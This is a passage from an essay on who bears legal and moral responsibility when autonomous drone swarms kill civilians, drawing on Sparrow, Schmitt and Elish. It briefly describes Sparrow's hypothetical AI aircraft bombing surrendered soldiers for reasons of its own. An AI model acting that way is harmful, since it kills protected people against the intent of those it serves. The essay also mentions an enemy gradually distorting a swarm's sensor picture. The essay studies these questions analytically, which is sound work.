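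The same three readings can therefore lead to an attack or to none, depending on a rule that people chose before the flight. Oktenli sensibly proposes that lawyers examine this rule when they review a new weapon, so that they can say where a person exercises judgement in each mode. But he goes too far when he writes that the human decision "is being designed out". Someone still chooses the rule and launches the swarm, although that person knows much less about the eventual target than a pilot would.

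### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the paper on minotaurs, thinks a decision made so early may not be enough. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the people killed in it, and that otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because of a malfunction.

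Sparrow then looks for someone to hold responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they cannot predict or control everything it does. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more a machine makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame the officer for them. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way we took as seriously as human suffering, and Sparrow doubts any machine ever could.

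This leaves a gap in which the machine is too independent for others to answer for it but has too little moral understanding to answer for itself. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier. An army could close the gap by always holding the officer responsible, but it would then risk punishing someone for events outside his or her control. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

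He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem only until faster combat and vulnerable radio links pushed armies to drop the requirement. He also asks whether, even with the requirement in place, we can blame a pilot who attacks because an AI has wrongly marked something as hostile. Patriot crews had faced much the same difficulty four years earlier.

### Schmitt's reply

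Schmitt's reply to Human Rights Watch, which had made a similar argument, also applies to Sparrow. A person may have no control over a particular attack and still be responsible for what the weapon does, because people program it and decide where to use it. In Schmitt's view, an operator who sends a weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters into an area with both commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A commander who ordered it would be criminally responsible too.

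Others also look for responsibility among the people around the machine. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. Michael Robillard concludes in the Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us".

Sparrow and Schmitt disagree less about present-day drones than it first appears. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and a drone that compares camera images with a list of vehicle types has no reasons of its own, so by his argument the officer can answer for it. Schmitt's examples are cases in which someone programmed a weapon to commit a crime or used a plainly unsuitable one. It is harder to say who answers for the attack on the bus, because the officer chose a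 lawful type of target and a limited area.

### Who answers for the bus

The officer can't treat the loss of contact as a surprise if the enemy often jammed that road. Someone also chose to have the drones continue when they could have waited or returned. The supervisor could not save the passengers once the link was down, and answers only for the first ten minutes, for instance for leaving the search area unchanged if the camera showed people gathering at a bus stop.

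How foreseeable the attack was depends on the traffic and the software. If one bus an hour uses the road, at a time the officer doesn't know, a 40-minute search has a two-in-three chance of meeting it. If the software mistakes one bus in 100 for an armoured vehicle, the chance of an attack on the bus is one in 150. If it mistakes half of them, the chance is one in three. The law sets no figure at which a risk becomes too high, and Schmitt points out that it requires reasonableness, not perfection. But an officer who knew the chance was one in three could hardly call the attack unforeseeable.

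The table shows how the officer's state of mind changes the result.

| The officer's position | War crime by the officer? | Other responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the drones to hit the bus | Yes | The state |
| Expected a bus and knew the software could not tell buses from armoured vehicles | Yes, on Schmitt's view | The state |
| Knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Disputed | Probably the state, perhaps discipline |
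| Never read the test results, which showed the risk | Probably not | Probably the state, perhaps discipline |
| Checked the tests and the road and had no reason to expect a bus | No | Perhaps none |

The third row describes recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Bo and colleagues report that lawyers disagree on whether recklessness about the effects of an attack is enough for a war crime. They add that the crime of indiscriminate attack has no agreed international definition, and that failing to take precautions is not a crime in itself. The law is therefore less settled than Schmitt's examples suggest. In a 2023 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the SIPRI researchers list legal clarification as their first lesson, because nobody can establish a violation without knowing what the rules require.

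Knowledge of the danger may also be divided among several people. Perhaps the planner knew the bus timetable, an engineer knew how often the software mistook buses for armoured vehicles, and the officer knew neither. None of them understood the danger well enough to be guilty of a crime. State responsibility covers this case better because it can take into account the conduct of everyone who acted for the state. The army might have broken its duty to take precautions by failing to give the officer the timetable and the error rate.

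In the last row, the passengers are dead, but perhaps nobody has broken the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the duty of distinction. A civilian death does not by itself prove a breach of that duty, whether a drone or a careful human pilot made the mistake, so this gap in legal responsibility is not unique to drones.

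But swarms could make such cases more common. A pilot who sees the passengers through a camera and fires anyway has the knowledge that a criminal court looks for. When the drones have no link to an operator, nobody sees the passengers, and the army may be harder to prosecute because its people knew less. Governments could reduce this problem by clearly requiring armies to find out how often the software fails before launching drones without a link.

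Sparrow's worry about fairness is most convincing for a swarm whose members affect one another in ways that tests on single drones don't reveal. The officer may know that surprises are possible without knowing what they will be. Schmitt could reply that the fault lies in launching such a swarm near a village. That reply is convincing if the officer knew about the problem and had another weapon. If the army had certified the swarm as predictable, the people who tested and approved it have more to answer for.

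### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people may blame whoever was closest to the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and chose to keep the reactor running.

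In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The person behind the wheel had a job more like a drone supervisor's, because she was supposed to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Video showed her looking down shortly before the crash. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that she might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking did not work while that software was driving.

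Official standards can have the same effect. Elish explains that under American certification rules, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Any failure in the handover then looks like the pilot's fault. A swarm that gives its supervisor five seconds to veto a strike could likewise meet its specification, and an inquiry that checked only the specification would fault only the supervisor.

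Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could detect the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and by the time the press covered the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A drone supervisor who had lost contact with the swarm would be in a similar position. Giving supervisors a veto but too little time to use it would make them easier to blame, which could protect the army and the manufacturer without protecting any civilians.

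Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Her handful of well-known accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly, and some of the operators involved did make serious mistakes. Military inquiries can also identify causes beyond the operator, as the British board did when it named eight factors in the loss of the Tornado.

### Before anyone blames the supervisor

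Suppose the link had held and the supervisor had approved the attack on the bus. Blaming the supervisor would be fair if the screen showed a clear picture and the supervisor had been trained to recognise buses from above, had 15 seconds to look, and had a working way to refuse. If the screen showed only a symbol marked "armoured vehicle", the designers would bear more of the responsibility.

In the veto example, eight targets went unreviewed because of the staffing, and the supervisor was not at fault for that. But a supervisor could still be at fault for using the minute to review tanks in an open field while a target beside the school was waiting.

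Supervisors also need the authority to use their judgement. They should be able to stop one drone or the whole swarm, and to refuse more drones when they can't keep up. A right to refuse means little if commanders punish every refusal that turns out to be mistaken. If a commander orders a supervisor to approve faster, the commander should share responsibility for what the supervisor then misses.

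An inquiry can judge all this only with good records. Oktenli suggests recording:

- which sensors agreed and which did not
- how probable the software considered its identification, and what it was based on
- when each step happened
- whether the identification changed back and forth before the attack

These records would explain the software's behaviour. To understand the supervisor's situation, investigators would also need to know what was on the screen at each moment, how many other targets were waiting, when the link failed and when any order to stop reached the drone. If the log recorded the supervisor's click to the millisecond but not who chose the staffing or the lost-contact setting, investigators would be more likely to focus on the person at the console. The army should therefore keep records of those earlier decisions, the test results and any warnings from soldiers in the same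 file.

Good logs could make some inquiries easier than they are with human pilots, whose reasoning leaves no record unless they describe it. Bo and colleagues agree this is possible, but warn that software nobody can explain could make other cases harder. If one-way drones have destroyed their records, investigators may have to rely on drones that didn't explode, as they did after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

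Even a complete log records only what the sensors and software registered, which may be false. Oktenli gives the example of an enemy who gradually distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks. The records would look consistent. Investigators would have to compare them with evidence from outside the swarm, such as witnesses, wreckage or satellite images, before concluding that the supervisor should have noticed.
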